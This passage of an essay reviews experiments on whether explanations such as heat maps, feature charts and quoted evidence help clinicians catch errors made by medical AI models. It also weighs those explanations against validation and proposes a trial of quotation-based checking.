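| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost because of the biased model. The difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from heat maps, but they clearly didn't solve the problem.

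A heat map is harder to check than a quotation because it only marks a place on the image, and the clinician has to work out what the model might have found there. She can compare a highlighted phrase, such as "suspicious for lymphovascular invasion", directly with the label. Clinicians may well catch more errors with quotations than they did with heat maps, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

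### Two patients the model should have admitted

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, also planted errors. They tested CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. It accounts for how severe the COVID-19 is likely to become, but not for emergencies caused by the cancer or its treatment. Twenty-three professionals, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, decided whether to admit ten invented patients.

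Participants saw only CORONET's recommendation and score for the first five patients. For the other five, they also saw a plot of earlier patients that showed CORONET's mistakes, and a bar chart of the features that contributed to the score. CORONET wrongly recommended sending one patient home in each set. Daniel, in the first set, had kidney trouble and a dangerous reaction to the breakdown of his tumour after chemotherapy. Christine, in the second, needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy.

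The researchers report that explanations reduced automation bias but encouraged confirmation bias and too much reliance on the model in a significant share of participants. The reduction in automation bias is hard to interpret because each condition had only one wrong recommendation and everyone saw the patients in the same order. Christine's case may have been easier than Daniel's, or the participants may have learned by then what information the tool does not use.

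As the planted errors show, CORONET's recommendation can be wrong because of something it did not consider, even when its bar chart is entirely accurate about the features it used. A professional would catch the error by noticing that chemotherapy is missing from the chart, which takes knowledge of the patient and of what the chart should include. This is why FDA recommends telling doctors about missing information. A system that quotes only the passages it used would need to state separately what it had not looked for.

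### Explanations that clinicians valued

Of the 23 participants in Wysocki and colleagues' study, 20 wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. Yet the researchers found no significant change in participants' reported trust, satisfaction or understanding after adding explanations.

A larger study seems to contradict this. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses measurements such as heart rate, not notes. The participants saw three types of explanation for each of five invented patients:

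- An attribution gives each measurement a score for how much it contributed. The researchers calculated the scores with integrated gradients, the method EviGen uses for its chunks of text.
- A counterfactual shows which measurements would have to be different for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold.
- A rule lists conditions that are enough for the prediction, such as a heart rate above 92 together with a respiratory rate above 20.

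After each explanation, participants rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) whether it had increased their trust in the predictions and their understanding of the model.

| Type of explanation | Increased trust | Increased understanding of the model | Changes to the ranking of important measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
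| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The two studies may have reached different results because they asked about trust differently. Brown and colleagues asked people whether an explanation had increased their trust, and people may agree out of politeness or because it sounds reasonable. Wysocki and colleagues asked each participant the same questions twice and compared the answers, which is a better way to find a change, although 23 participants are too few to detect a small one.

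The last column of the table depends less on opinion. Before seeing any explanation, the participants ranked the five measurements they considered most important, and they could change the ranking after each explanation. On average they changed fewer than one of the five. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can improve decisions, but they did not measure whether the new rankings were better.

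The study also can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. The model rated all five patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they would look high risk to clinicians, so clinicians had no false alarms to reject. An explanation that increases trust in every prediction would score very well here, but it would also make wrong predictions more dangerous. Brown and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong. They cite Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, among others, but note that it did not use an actual model's predictions.

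The participants' preferences are still useful for design. Thirty of the 39 preferred a short list of the most important measurements to a complete one, and 18 wanted to see more than one type of explanation. A system that quotes the record could meet both preferences by showing one or two sentences first and the rest on request, but clinicians have to know that a short list leaves out more.

### The objection that explanations give false assurance

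Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021) that doctors and regulators should expect little from explanations that a second program computes for a model that people can't interpret. Such an explanation is a plausible story fitted to the prediction afterwards, and it may not describe how the model works. A doctor who finds it convincing may wrongly think she understands the model. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, and to require clinical trials where necessary.

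Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that a heat map doesn't show which features of the highlighted area a model used. The highlighted part of a lung may contain both signs of pneumonia and irrelevant detail, and a doctor tends to assume that the model responded to the signs she would have used herself. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation, meaning tests of how well the model performs on many patients, including patients from other hospitals.

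Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. Regulators would still require a trial even if they had a convincing account of how a drug works. Similarly, a hospital should test a model before using it, even if the model's highlights are convincing.

Jabbour and colleagues' results support this view. The clinicians in their study could see the heat maps and still made many wrong diagnoses by following a biased model. Ordinary validation that compared the model's accuracy for patients over and under 80 could have exposed the bias before any clinician saw the model.

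### What a quotation adds to validation

A doctor can check a model's label against the highlighted text without knowing how the model works, which isn't possible with a heat map. If the model labels a report "lymphovascular invasion: present" and the highlighted sentence says that the pathologist identified none, the doctor can see that the label is wrong, whether or not the model used that sentence.

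A quotation beside each label also helps a doctor look for individual errors, which validation can't identify. If tests show that a model labels 97% of reports like hers correctly, she can expect three errors in every hundred, but she won't know which reports they are in. The quotations give her a quick way to check. Reading a few dozen correct quotations, however, wouldn't show her whether the model is right 97% of the time or 90%. A hospital therefore needs validation to decide whether to use a model, and quotations to check individual entries.

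The claim that doctors can catch errors when shown the evidence holds best when a sentence in the record can settle the question and the system shows the whole sentence. Most database entries and many billing codes can be checked this way. The reader also has to know enough to judge the sentence, as the difference between lay raters and professional coders showed.

Doctors are less likely to catch errors when the evidence they are shown is true but incomplete. A doctor who checks the outdated sentence about warfarin from the earlier example against its source will find that it matches and be misled. Without the quotation, she might have looked up the patient's current medication herself and avoided the mistake. Systems can reduce this danger by showing the date of the quoted text and by searching for evidence against a finding as well as for it.

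The reply fails almost completely for forecasts such as EviGen's or CEDAR's, because the predicted risk can be wrong even when every quotation is genuine. Babic, Ghassemi and their colleagues are right that validation matters more for such systems.

The reply also shows only that a doctor can check a quotation, and the law requires only that she be able to. It would take an experiment to find out whether she does so on a busy afternoon, after 50 correct labels in a row. None of the experiments above compared how many errors clinicians caught when given the same right and wrong answers with and without a quoted passage.

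An experiment to test this would not be difficult to design. Researchers could have a current model label pathology reports with known findings, then introduce several kinds of error: labels that the quotation contradicts, labels that a true but incomplete quotation seems to support, and omitted findings. They could randomly assign doctors to see the labels with or without quotations, and give all of them the full reports. They would record how long the doctors took, how many of their decisions were correct, how many errors of each kind they caught, and how many correct labels they rejected.

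Levy and colleagues' results suggest that quotations should help most with labels that the quoted text contradicts. They may do harm where the model has left something out, if doctors who have checked every highlight feel that they have checked the whole report.
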